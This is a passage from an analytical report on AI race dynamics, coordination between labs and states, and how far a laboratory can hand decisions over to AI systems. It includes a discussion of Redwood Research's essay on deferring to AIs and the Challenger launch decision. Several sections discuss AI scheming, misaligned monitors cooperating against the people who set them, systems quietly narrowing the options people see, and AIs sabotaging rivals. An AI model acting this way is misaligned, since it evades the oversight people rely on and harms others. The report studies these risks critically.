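Laboratories that use similar methods and tests, however, probably make similar mistakes. The chance that at least one of five errs may therefore be little higher than the chance that a single one does, and their agreement is weaker evidence too. Conformity can also block good actions, and the essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. When an action needs everyone's consent, as many treaties do, a single pessimist can stop it even if it is good.

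### When competitors wait for each other

The laboratory also learns from a competitor's launch. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can each deploy an AI now or test it privately and decide later. Deploying now wins a larger share of the market and shows everyone whether the system is safe. If it is unsafe, the firm withdraws the system and pays for part of the harm.

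The firms can fall short of their maximum joint profit in two ways. They may both deploy too early to get the larger share, or they may hold back too much, each hoping the other will take the risk of finding out whether the technology is safe. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the outcome changes from racing to too little deployment. If the chance is high enough, neither firm deploys, which also maximises their joint profit.

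Racing is more likely if the rivals' systems are similar. A head start is valuable mainly when both systems turn out to be safe, because an unsafe competitor drops out anyway. If each system has a 60 percent chance of being safe, both are safe 36 percent of the time when the chances are independent, and 60 percent of the time when the systems share every flaw. Choi and colleagues note that AI companies increasingly build on similar methods, which would strengthen the incentive to rush.

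Similarity also makes a competitor's launch more informative. A firm whose own tests are poor therefore has reason to wait and watch. But if its tests reveal more than watching a competitor would, the competitor's entry makes it keener to enter too. Some races then happen only because each firm expects the other to enter, which Choi and colleagues describe as a fear of missing out.

In the running example, the rival's system probably shares some risks with candidate C, so a visible failure by the rival should lower the laboratory's confidence in C. But the laboratory can plan to learn this way only if the failure is limited and someone can withdraw the system. Choi and colleagues assume that both conditions hold. If the first failure could be too severe to recover from, a laboratory that waits to see what happens to the rival would lose the race without being able to use what it learned.

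The number of competitors also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing towards AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms favour speed more, which raises the risk of doom if AGI arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that a firm would suffer anyway from a catastrophe caused by a competitor, so it may as well try to win.

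More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They can also make the result safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because each firm has room for both speed and safety, but they increase the risk when there are more. Limiting computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a few developers. The economists suggest limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

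This conclusion is in tension with the worry about concentrated power, which the model leaves out because it measures only speed and the risk of doom. Merging developers reduces the pressure to rush, but it also leaves fewer people to notice a mistake.

### Moving the deadline

A laboratory or government can also try to change the deadline. Tan proposes that a company deposit money before deploying a system and lose it if the system lacks an independent safety certificate. In Tan's formula, the company loses the deposit only if its system is misaligned, and the deposit must be twice *D*, the cost of global ruin, for the leading company to take everyone's losses into account. Tan accepts that no one could deposit that much but argues that smaller deposits would still help.

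With *V* at 100, a deposit of 350 would be enough to cancel the 70-point advantage of leading. If the company were certain to lose the deposit whenever it deployed without a certificate, 70 would be enough. Either deposit requires an authority that can collect from both players. A deposit that binds one country's laboratories but not another's may only change who wins.

The rivals could also share the prize. With the same figures, the follower would need about 44 percent of the prize for following to be as good as leading. If the rival has only an 80 percent chance of deploying when the player waits, 21 percent is enough to remove the gain from deploying. So prize-sharing and evidence of a rival's restraint reinforce each other. The follower also has to believe that a winner with an overwhelming advantage would still share the prize.

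**Deploying the best-tested system.** Competitors could agree to test all their candidates and deploy whichever does best, whoever built it. Suppose the rival's system is just like C, including in how its risks depend on the difficulty of alignment, and both systems take the 90 percent accurate test. The best plan is to deploy one that passes, or A if neither does. This plan is worth about 78 points, compared with 72.3 if the laboratory tests only its own C, and 58 if it deploys B at once. The agreement adds a second chance of finding an aligned system and removes the need to rush the tests.

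The gain depends on how the laboratory rates the rival's aims. If C fails and the rival's system passes, the rival's system has an 87 percent chance of being aligned with its makers' intentions. The laboratory would still prefer its own B if it gave those intentions a fidelity below about 63. Between hostile states, the agreement might therefore break down when it was needed. Both sides would also be tempted to train their systems to pass, so a third party would have to run the test and keep it secret. The builder of the losing system would want a share of the benefits before agreeing.

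**Slowing down together.** In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for *pacing the frontier*, or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, safety advances at speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1, and the risk of disaster begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

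If both firms race instead of pacing, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If the hazard from racing, expressed as a single rate, is lower than this, pacing cannot last because either firm would do better by racing. A firm that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α, and if the hazard is higher than that, endless racing is unstable. Between these two values, both racing and pacing are stable. For example, with *g* at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, only racing is stable below a hazard of 0.5, and racing is unstable above 1.

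In the middle range, the result depends on what each side expects the other to do, as in the test of Tan's argument. Greater danger favours restraint here, even though the firms care only about their own lost profits. Faster safety research also helps, because it lowers both limits.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm that keeps its internal models secret until release can build up a lead before its rival notices. For hazards in the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing collapses if the delay before the rival notices exceeds a maximum. With a constant hazard, a discount rate of 3 and the values of *g*, α and β above, that maximum is about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Outside evaluators who can see internal models would shorten the delay before the rival notices.

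This appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing more about rivals raises the risk. In their model, teams choose a safety level and cannot punish a rival for cheating. Firms in the newer model watch each other and respond, so information lets each one hold back only as long as the other does. Information about rivals is therefore safer when the parties have an agreement to enforce than when they are just racing.

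**A moratorium between states.** Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach the opposite conclusion to Tan about the size of the catastrophe. Each of two states either pauses, which makes its own system safe, or races with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Depending on how costly the catastrophe is and how far apart the states are, there are four possible situations:

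- Both states prefer to pause whatever the other does.
- Both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Each will pause if it trusts the other to do so.
- The state in front pauses, while the one behind races to overtake it.

If the catastrophe is severe enough, a moratorium is in each state's own interest. This differs from Tan's result because a state that pauses in this model removes the risk from its own system, while in Tan's comparison a catastrophe is equally likely whether a player leads or follows. The last situation is the most troubling for a careful leader, because its restraint gives the other state a chance to get ahead.

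Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible, citing expert statements and polls that show growing concern about AI. But public concern affects a government's choice only if the government shares it or has to answer for ignoring it. The assumption that a pause makes a state's own system completely safe is also optimistic.

Fudenberg and Koh report that OpenAI's Sam Altman and other heads of American AI companies soon voiced support for Amodei's call. One way to act on it would be to agree on a series of capability limits. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards.

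In the running example, a capability limit set just below C would rule out both C and any equally capable rival system until its developer had shown adequate safeguards. Meanwhile, the laboratory could deploy B with less fear that a stronger system would overtake it. This works only if each side can tell whether the other is keeping to the limit.

That requires a measure of capability that both sides accept. One possibility is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. But two systems that predict text equally well could differ greatly in what they can do, and a developer might find ways to make a system look less capable than it is. A laboratory that kept to the limit could then lose its lead to one that evaded it.

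## Deciding how much to hand over

A laboratory that cannot move its deadline can still limit how much depends on the system it picks. It can give different tasks to different systems and keep some for people, whereas so far this report has compared A, B and C as candidates for the whole job. A *handover* gives a system authority to make decisions without a person checking each one, and it can cover one area or everything.

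Suppose the laboratory puts A in charge and uses C only for research that people check. If C is aligned, its help raises A's fidelity from 60 to 75. If C is misaligned, the checks stop it 90% of the time, which leaves A's fidelity at 60, and the other 10% of the time there is a catastrophe. Assume also that the two systems fail independently at any given level of alignment difficulty. The arrangement is then worth 0.95 × (0.90 × 75 + 0.10 × 0.90 × 60) = 69.3 if alignment is easy and 48.2 if it is hard, or 58.7 on average.

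That is slightly more than the 58 points for B alone. But B is better if the checks stop a misaligned C less than about 86 percent of the time, and below about 58 percent the laboratory should use A without C's help.

### Accuracy, values and reach

Herrmann and colleagues ask when a person should let a system decide for them. The answer depends on the system's accuracy (how well its beliefs match the facts), its values, and its reach (the options open to it). A financial adviser who charges high fees doesn't share all the client's aims but may know enough to be worth hiring.

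Trusting a system with every possible decision is far more demanding. Even if the system has the same values as the person, the person needs *total trust* in its beliefs. On learning that the system expects some quantity to be at least *t*, the person must expect it to be at least *t* too:

**E[X | the system's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every t**

Herrmann and colleagues prove that if the values may differ as well, near-perfect agreement is necessary for the person never to lose by handing over a decision. The system must prefer every action that the person would prefer after learning what the system believes and wants. If the two would choose different actions in even one situation, one can construct a decision in which those actions are the only options in that situation and the choice in every other situation makes no difference. The person loses by letting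 the system make that decision.

The theorem assumes that any such decision could come up, and it treats a disagreement about something trivial the same as one about human survival. So it shows that someone who wants a guarantee for every decision needs almost complete agreement, but it doesn't show that full trust would turn out badly on average.

When the range of decisions is narrower, much less agreement is needed. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50 percent chance of rain and can buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. A forecaster always says either 60 or 40 percent, but is very underconfident: it always rains after "60" and never after "40". If the ticket's price is 0.50, the forecaster buys only when it is going to rain and gains 0.25 on average, while the person alone would gain nothing on average. If the price is below 0.40 or above 0.60, the forecaster does what the person would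 have done anyway. The person should therefore leave this decision to the forecaster whatever the price, even though they would sometimes disagree once the person heard the forecast. For example, after "60" the forecaster would refuse a ticket at 0.90, but the person, knowing the forecaster's record, would buy it.

Reach can outweigh both accuracy and values. In another of the paper's examples, Alice can open three boxes, while Bob can open the same three and two better ones. They have the same beliefs and values, but Alice averages 0.67 a box and Bob 1.9, so Bob would be worth hiring even for a fee of 1. Greater reach can also do harm, because a capable system has bad options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation.

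### A worked example of delegation

Herrmann and colleagues also work through a case in which better information and worse values have opposite effects. Alice's box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal chances. She can open it and take what is inside, or leave it shut and get nothing. On her own, she opens it and gets 2 on average.

Bob could decide for her. He first looks into another box, which rules out one value for Alice's box. But he sees every payoff as either 4 higher or 3 lower than Alice does, with equal chances. If he sees an 8, for example, he knows that Alice's box holds −5 or 3, an average of −1. He opens her box if he adds 4 and leaves it shut if he subtracts 3.

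| Alice's box | Value Bob sees elsewhere | Alice gets, if Bob adds 4 | Alice gets, if Bob subtracts 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −5 | 3 | −5 | 0 |
| −5 | 8 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | −5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | −5 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 0 |

The twelve results are equally likely and add up to 23, so delegating yields an average of 23/12. Acting alone yields 24/12, so Alice should keep the decision, though the margin is small. If Bob's values weren't distorted, delegating would yield 28/12. His extra information therefore adds 4/12 to Alice's average result, and his distorted values subtract 5/12.

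The paper scores Alice and Bob by losses minus gains instead of average payoff. Lower is better, and a missed gain counts as a loss. Herrmann and colleagues give −24/12 for Alice and −11/12 for Bob, which makes Bob look far worse. But their sum of Bob's gains omits a 3 and an 8 that appear in their table of the twelve states. Including them raises his gains from 32/12 to 43/12 and brings his score to −22/12, close to Alice's.

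The table also conflicts with the paper's formal definition by counting a loss that Bob avoids as a gain. The definition counts only the winning boxes he opens, which makes his gains 33/12 and his score −12/12. Alice comes out ahead in every version, so the paper's conclusion about this case stands.

The formal definition can give the wrong answer in other cases, because it amounts to:

**score = missed gains − average payoff**

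When Bob leaves a winning box shut, his payoff falls, and the score then counts that loss a second time, which penalises caution. The paper's next example shows how much this can matter. The box now holds −400, 25, 100 or 225. On her own, Alice never opens it and gets nothing. Bob again looks into another box, dislikes risk, and charges 50.

Under the formal definition, Alice's missed gains give her a score of 87.5, while Bob scores about 21, so she should hire him, as the paper also concludes. But Bob's decisions earn her only about 23 a box before his fee. After the fee, she loses an average of about 2 a box if he charges only for the boxes he opens, and about 27 if he always charges. A laboratory comparing systems should use the average payoff instead of this score.

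### Relying on a system for some cases only

The box example assumes that Alice knows the odds of Bob's distortions. Fudenberg and Liang drop that assumption. In the June 2026 revision of their paper, an AI chooses which patients get a risky treatment. Treating a patient who benefits is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The AI is either fully aligned or tries to do as much harm as it can, and nobody knows which.

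The person in charge knows only what share of each group would benefit. They can set how many patients the AI treats and restrict the information it receives. They judge each plan by a weighted average of its best and worst cases, as in Hurwicz's rule.

Suppose 4/9 of the patients in a group would benefit from treatment. With unlimited information and permission to treat 4/9 of the group, an aligned AI picks exactly the right patients, for a gain of 0.44 per person. A hostile one picks only the wrong patients, for a loss of 0.44. Capping the number of treatments reduces both figures by the same amount, so even the best available policies add one unit of possible loss for each unit of possible gain. Anyone who puts more than half the weight on the worst case should therefore not use the AI at all.

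Restricting the information in the data improves the trade-off between the best and worst cases. Suppose the data cannot single out any set of patients of whom fewer than a third would benefit, so the AI may learn who would clearly benefit but not who would clearly suffer. If the AI may treat one patient in six, the best case is a gain of 0.167 per person and the worst is a loss of 0.056. Someone who puts 5/8 of the weight on the worst case should accept this plan, though they would reject the unrestricted one.

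With several groups, the best plan relies on the AI for some and not for others. The paper's formulas imply a simple limit for each group:

**highest acceptable weight on the worst case = 1 ÷ (2 × share of patients the default gets right)**

The default is whichever is better without the AI, treating everyone or treating no one.

| Age group | Share who benefit | Default | Default is right for | Stop relying on the AI when the worst case gets |
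| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–39 | 44% | Treat no one | 56% | 90% of the weight |
| 40–75 | 70% | Treat everyone | 70% | 71% of the weight |
| Over 75 | 10% | Treat no one | 90% | 56% of the weight |

A cautious person first stops delegating the decisions that a simple rule already gets mostly right, because an aligned AI can improve them only a little and a hostile one can make them much worse. They keep using the AI longest for decisions where the rule is hardly better than guessing.

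This advice fits medicine and lending better than AI strategy. When a laboratory has to decide whether to build a more powerful successor, people may also do little better than guess, but one bad decision could be fatal. Fudenberg and Liang allow for unequal stakes by changing the success rate at which treatment becomes worthwhile. If a wrong treatment does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, treating a group is worthwhile only if at least 90 percent of its patients benefit. But the model requires a known success rate for each group and an AI that cannot break its quota, and a laboratory may have neither. The model also leaves out partly aligned systems.

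Fudenberg and Liang's September 2025 version used a cruder safeguard that is easier to apply. If 25 percent of people need treatment and the AI sees only one attribute, which sets 1 percent of the population apart, it can cause the mistreatment of at most 1 percent. A laboratory could give a new system a very small share of its decisions, provided that no single decision can do great damage.

Some decisions are about amounts, such as how much computing power to give a project. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that knows the right amount but always wants more. The person in charge has no probabilities for how much the work will need and wants to keep the largest possible regret small.

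Suppose amounts range from 0 to 100 and the agent is always biased toward getting 50 more than it should. If the agent decides freely, the amount can be off by as much as 50, and the same is true if the person always grants 50. No fixed rule does better than these two. Letting the agent decide is the best fixed rule if the bias is smaller than 50, and always granting 50 is best if it is larger.

A partly random rule does better. It always permits a default of about 41, never permits anything between 41 and 59, and sometimes permits a range above 59, with limits set by lottery. The gap helps because an agent that wants slightly more than the default can get it only by making a large jump, which even a greedy agent wants only when the need is fairly high. The worst typical error (the root mean square over the lottery) falls from 50 to 41.

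The rule still works if the person knows only an upper limit on the bias. But it assumes that the agent errs in one known direction and has goals close to the person's, so it suits an overeager system but not a scheming one.

### When limited authority stops being limited

A laboratory may hand over more than it intends. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI systems, which can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even when managers still approve every decision. If a candidate system presents three plans and leaves out a fourth, the committee's vote decides little because the system has already narrowed the choice. Asking people to draw up their own options first would help,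 but it takes much of the time the system was supposed to save.

Human checks can also make a system look ready for more authority than it should have. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) recommends judging a system by how often it succeeds before anyone corrects its work. Suppose a system is right 80 percent of the time and a checker fixes three quarters of its mistakes, so the finished work is 95 percent correct. If the laboratory removes the checker because 95 percent looks good enough, the error rate rises from 5 to 20 percent.

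The people who check an AI's work may get worse at it too. People learn to judge difficult work largely by doing it, and those who only review an AI's plans will slowly lose the ability to make their own. Nobody notices this while the system performs well. A laboratory that wants to be able to take decisions back must keep some people doing the work themselves, even while this looks like a waste of money.

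### Full handover and the least capable system

Partial handover may be too slow if rivals let their own systems decide everything. Redwood Research's essay on deferring to AIs considers full handover instead, but it mostly assumes that something else has already ruled out scheming. That is a large assumption, because the essay also estimates that scheming accounts for most of the remaining risk for a careful developer with months of lead time.

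The essay gives other reasons, besides easier alignment, for preferring systems that are only just capable enough. Such systems do less damage if someone steals or misuses them, and people can keep them under control for longer while testing them. A laboratory that has trained a system too powerful to control may deploy it irresponsibly even after finding signs of scheming.

A more capable system would work faster, but Redwood Research expects this to matter little. AIs at the level of top human experts might already run more than 30 times as fast as people, and the slow part is people preparing the handover. Suppose people need four months to prepare, and the AIs then have to do work that would take people 20 months. At 20 times human speed that work takes one month, and at 500 times it takes about a day. The faster system therefore cuts the total only from five months to about four.

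The argument is weaker if the AIs have more to do. The slower system would need six months to do ten years of human work, and the faster one about a week. Redwood Research accepts that a more capable system could then be the better choice, but thinks this situation is unlikely.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows how capable a system must be to do the work. The work may require learning from limited data as well as the best human experts do. A system with that skill could train on far more data than any person sees in a lifetime, so it might soon far exceed people in most fields. In that case, even the least capable system that suffices could be very dangerous. Redwood Research guesses that the work doesn't require this skill, but isn't confident.

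In the running example, the advice is to choose A if it can do the work, but B comes out ahead in the table. The advice and the table can be consistent if A's fidelity of 60 is only a starting point and A builds better successors.

### Whether a good start corrects itself

Redwood Research hopes that if the first AIs are aligned, wise and competent enough, they will make their successors more so, and so on. Its essay calls this a "Basin of Good Deference", because a system that starts inside it tends to move towards the centre. The first AIs therefore don't have to be perfect. People can also make up for their weaknesses, for example by making the strategic choices until later AIs can take over.

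How much this helps depends on whether mistakes shrink or grow from one generation to the next. Suppose the first AIs have a 5 percent chance of building a badly misaligned successor, and the work takes ten generations.

| Chance of failure with each new generation | Chance that all ten succeed |
| --- | --- |
| Halves | 90% |
| Stays at 5% | 60% |
| Grows by a quarter | 15% |

These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a good start isn't enough. Either trend is plausible, because better AIs should be better at safety research, but each generation also has to align something more capable than itself. People also cannot check this work well, so they might not notice if an AI did it badly.

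Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but unsure how hard it is to reach. It suggests aiming for AIs whose judgement matches that of top human experts in safety research, though those experts disagree strongly about what to do. The essay argues that evidence would settle many of these disagreements and that AIs could pursue several approaches at once, so poor judgement within the range of thoughtful experts would mostly waste effort. That is plausible for research, where a failed approach only wastes time, but less convincing for a single decision such as when to build the next generation of AIs.

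### Dividing the lead time

A laboratory with a lead over its rivals has to decide how much of that lead to spend preparing the handover to AIs and how much to leave for the AIs afterwards. In principle, it should hand over when the AIs would make better use of another week than people would. Redwood Research would spend most of the lead on preparation. It guesses that AIs given a good start and about a month of remaining lead would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks.

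Suppose the laboratory has four months. Apart from that 90 percent, the figures below are invented.

| Months before handover | Months after | Chance of a good start | Chance the AIs then succeed | Overall chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 40% | 97% | 39% |
| 2 | 2 | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 70% | 90% | 63% |
| 4 | 0 | 75% | 30% | 23% |

Three months of preparation is best here. If the AIs had only a 60 percent chance with one month and 85 percent with two, the best division would be two months of preparation and two months for the AIs. The laboratory is unlikely to know which case it faces, but the table suggests that leaving the AIs no time at all is a worse mistake than missing the best date by a few weeks.

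The AIs would also need time because keeping their successors safe takes effort that rivals may not make. Suppose the AIs split their effort equally between safety and capability, so they advance at half speed. A rival three months behind that works only on capability would catch up after six months. If safety took only a fifth of the AIs' effort, the lead would last 15 months. Redwood Research expects the AIs to be able to gain more time, for instance by negotiating with rivals or sabotaging them. Negotiation would be welcome, but sabotage could provoke the kind of conflict that the handover was supposed to prevent.

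Testing may use up much of the time before handover. If the AIs are to work alone for five months, a one-month trial would show how they behave over a fifth of that period. At 50 times human speed, they would do about four years of human work in the trial, and in fields such as strategy and philosophy, people may need many months to check it. Redwood Research expects testing to be "a huge mess" if people have to do it in a few months.

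The essay says that a rushed handover carries huge risks and that buying more time would be much better. It also argues against the opposite error, which is to delay the handover but keep building more powerful systems because that sounds less frightening than letting AIs decide. A company that does this takes on most of the danger anyway.

Redwood Research says that handing over even to AIs that are probably scheming might make sense when too little time is left. For example, if the fallback were worth 5 points instead of 30, C would need a confidence of only about 5 percent to beat it. But this conclusion depends on the fallback being that bad and the deadline being real, and people in a hurry are likely to misjudge both. It also assumes that a scheming system would cause nothing worse than a catastrophe valued at 0.

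### Using several systems together

The laboratory could compare answers from several systems instead of trusting one. Suppose two systems answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. The laboratory accepts an answer when they agree and sends the question to a person when they don't.

Suppose two systems each get 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 percent of questions and both are right on 81 percent. They agree on 82 percent of questions, and 1.2 percent of those answers are wrong. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on everything and 10 percent of the answers are wrong, so the second system adds nothing.

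| How the errors relate | Both wrong | They disagree | Wrong when they agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| Correlation of 0.2 | 2.8% | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| Correlation of 0.77 | 7.9% | 4.1% | 8.3% |
| Identical | 10% | 0% | 10% |

When systems share more errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A laboratory therefore can't judge safety by the rate of disagreement alone, since two identical systems would rarely disagree even when both were wrong.

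The two middle rows use correlations from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The models it tested are now old, and forecasting errors differ from wrong yes-or-no answers, so the third row is only a rough guide. But the errors of newer models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer.

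Combining answers from several systems can be less accurate than using the best one alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote among 15 models. The vote was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that were wrong mostly chose the same wrong answer. In medicine, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that groups of three models performed more like their average member than their best one, and that many of their dangerous mistakes were unanimous.

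Mixing different models gets rid of the mistakes peculiar to one model, but hard cases remain hard for all of them. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) studied teams made up of copies of one model. Because some cases are hard for every copy, the difficulty of the cases alone predicted joint errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as often as would be expected if the copies erred independently.

Redwood Research also suggests combining different styles of judgement, so that the AIs don't all reason like one school of experts. A commenter on its essay objected that human experts rarely combine styles this way. They act on their own views, and combining their views might copy that bias along with any others they share. The essay's author replied that the estimate already allowed for such biases, but agreed that companies might not want an AI that weighs views other than their own.

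How the laboratory combines the systems should depend on the decision. If the two systems' errors are independent, requiring both to approve an action cuts wrong approvals from 10 percent to 1 percent, but raises the share of acceptable actions that are blocked from 10 percent to 19 percent. The extra blocked actions are worth accepting for an irreversible step, but not for routine work.

All this evidence concerns honest mistakes. Two misaligned systems might also cooperate against the people who set them to watch each other, so the laboratory has to consider how likely both are to be misaligned. In the running example, C has a 40 percent chance of being misaligned, averaged across levels of alignment difficulty. If C is misaligned, B has about a 41 percent chance of being misaligned too, and A about 18 percent, assuming the systems fail independently at each level of difficulty. A is therefore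 the more trustworthy monitor for C, if it is capable enough to understand what C is doing.

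## Keeping to the rule under pressure

A laboratory can agree on tests, monitors and limits early and still abandon them in the last week. In the running example, suppose the committee decides to test C for a month, use it if it passes the 90 percent accurate test, and otherwise use B. If C fails, it has only a 14 percent chance of being aligned and is worth about 14 points, while B is worth 50, so the committee should follow its plan and use B. But the people who want C will look for flaws in the test, and with a rival close behind, others may want to believe them. If the committee dismisses half of all failures, the plan's value falls from 72.3 points to 64.7. If it dismisses all of them, the value is 57, the same as using C untested.

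### An experiment with a race

Most research on how competition erodes precautions uses mathematical models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran an experiment with paid participants. They recruited people online, paired them, and asked each to act for a company developing a technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

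Unsafe also paid more per round. Two players who both chose Safe earned 1 unit each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players got 50 each. The danger was a setback that wiped out everything a player had earned in the race. Only winners and tied players could suffer one, and the chance was:

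**risk of setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe**

The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The table shows what some simple plans would earn on average over nine rounds, the expected length of the race.

| Maximum risk | Rival always Unsafe: stay Safe | Rival always Unsafe: do the same | Rival always Safe: stay Safe | Rival always Safe: choose Unsafe once |
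| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5.4 | 61.2 | 59 | 109.2 |
| 60% | 5.4 | 27.2 | 59 | 103.0 |
| 90% | 5.4 | 6.8 | 59 | 99.4 |

When the maximum risk is 90 percent, copying a reckless rival gains almost nothing. But playing a single Unsafe round against a careful rival wins the race at a risk of only 10 percent, so a little recklessness is an advantage in every group.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60. They found no difference between the groups, which both chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time from the second round on. They also expected players' general attitude to risk to affect their choices, and measured it beforehand by having each player pick one of six gambles, from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. The gamble a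 player picked did not predict how the player raced.

The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how the first players behaved. This group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more often than the other two groups in a direct comparison. One of the paper's captions reverses the direction of this difference. The difference is not significant in a regression that controls for the players' age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The maximum risk may not explain the gap, because the groups also took part months apart and differed in make-up. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

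After finding no support for either prediction, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. When a rival chose Unsafe in one round, a player's odds of choosing it in the next were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. People who started with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

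The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048) and is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates are in the opposite direction, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose it again.

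Copying is better supported, but it also depends on the method. The preregistered version of the analysis lets each pair have its own typical level of Unsafe play. In that version, the effect of the rival's last move after a Safe choice is less than half as large and is just short of statistical significance. That method may be too strict, since two players who copy each other will also end up with similar levels of Unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these patterns shows cause and effect, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

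A simulation in which successful strategies spread through a population favours always choosing Unsafe at low risk, starting with Unsafe and then copying the rival at medium risk, and starting with Safe and then copying the rival at high risk. But the simulation fits the data best when success has very little influence on which strategies spread, so the fit does little to confirm the explanation.

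The stakes were tiny. Participants got £2 for taking part and could earn at most £5 more, and the prize for winning the race was £2. How people risk £2 is weak evidence of how an executive would treat a risk to the company, let alone to humanity. Only a reckless winner could be harmed in the game, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm everyone. Players could not talk, make agreements or consult a safety team, and they had two minutes for each decision.

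The game can show that people with no grudge against each other and little to gain may respond to one risky move with another. A laboratory should therefore expect its standards to be under the most pressure just after a rival has visibly cut corners. The experiment did not test whether a rule written beforehand would have helped.

### Who has to prove what

The 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* involved a written recommendation, expert objections and far higher stakes. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the rocket joints would be too stiff to work. They recommended waiting until the temperature reached at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), the joint temperature on the coldest earlier flight.

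NASA managers challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers asked for a break in the conference call, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then voted to withdraw the recommendation. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission investigating the accident that the usual burden of proof had been reversed. In a normal review, engineers had to show that a launch was safe, but that night he felt they had to prove beyond doubt that it was unsafe.

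Such a reversal can change the decision without any change in the evidence. Suppose the laboratory in the running example requires 90 percent confidence that a system is aligned before using it. With confidences of 87.5, 72.5 and 60 percent, A, B and C all fail. If the rule instead requires 90 percent confidence that a system is *misaligned* before rejecting it, all three pass. Uncertainty, which is usually high near a deadline, favours whichever side does not have to prove its case.

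The engineers could have made a stronger case. They focused on flights with damaged O-rings, and the damage had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The investigation looked at all the flights and found damage on all four with joints below 65 degrees, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley later used the data available before the launch to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure was at least 13 percent at 31 degrees and about 2 percent at 60.

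NASA's manager for the boosters, Lawrence Mulloy, objected that the eve of a launch was a bad time to invent new launch criteria. He was right, but his point supported setting a temperature limit months earlier, when no launch was at stake, rather than going ahead with the launch.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traces the problem further back. The joint's design did not allow for O-ring damage, but after shuttles returned safely with some, engineers and managers began to accept it, and then to accept slightly worse damage. Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*. On her account, nobody had to break a rule the night before the launch, because the rule had been weakening for years.

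A single disaster cannot show how often reversing the burden of proof leads to harm. People remember this meeting because of the disaster that followed, and forget overruled objections that came before safe flights.

### Approvals just before a deadline

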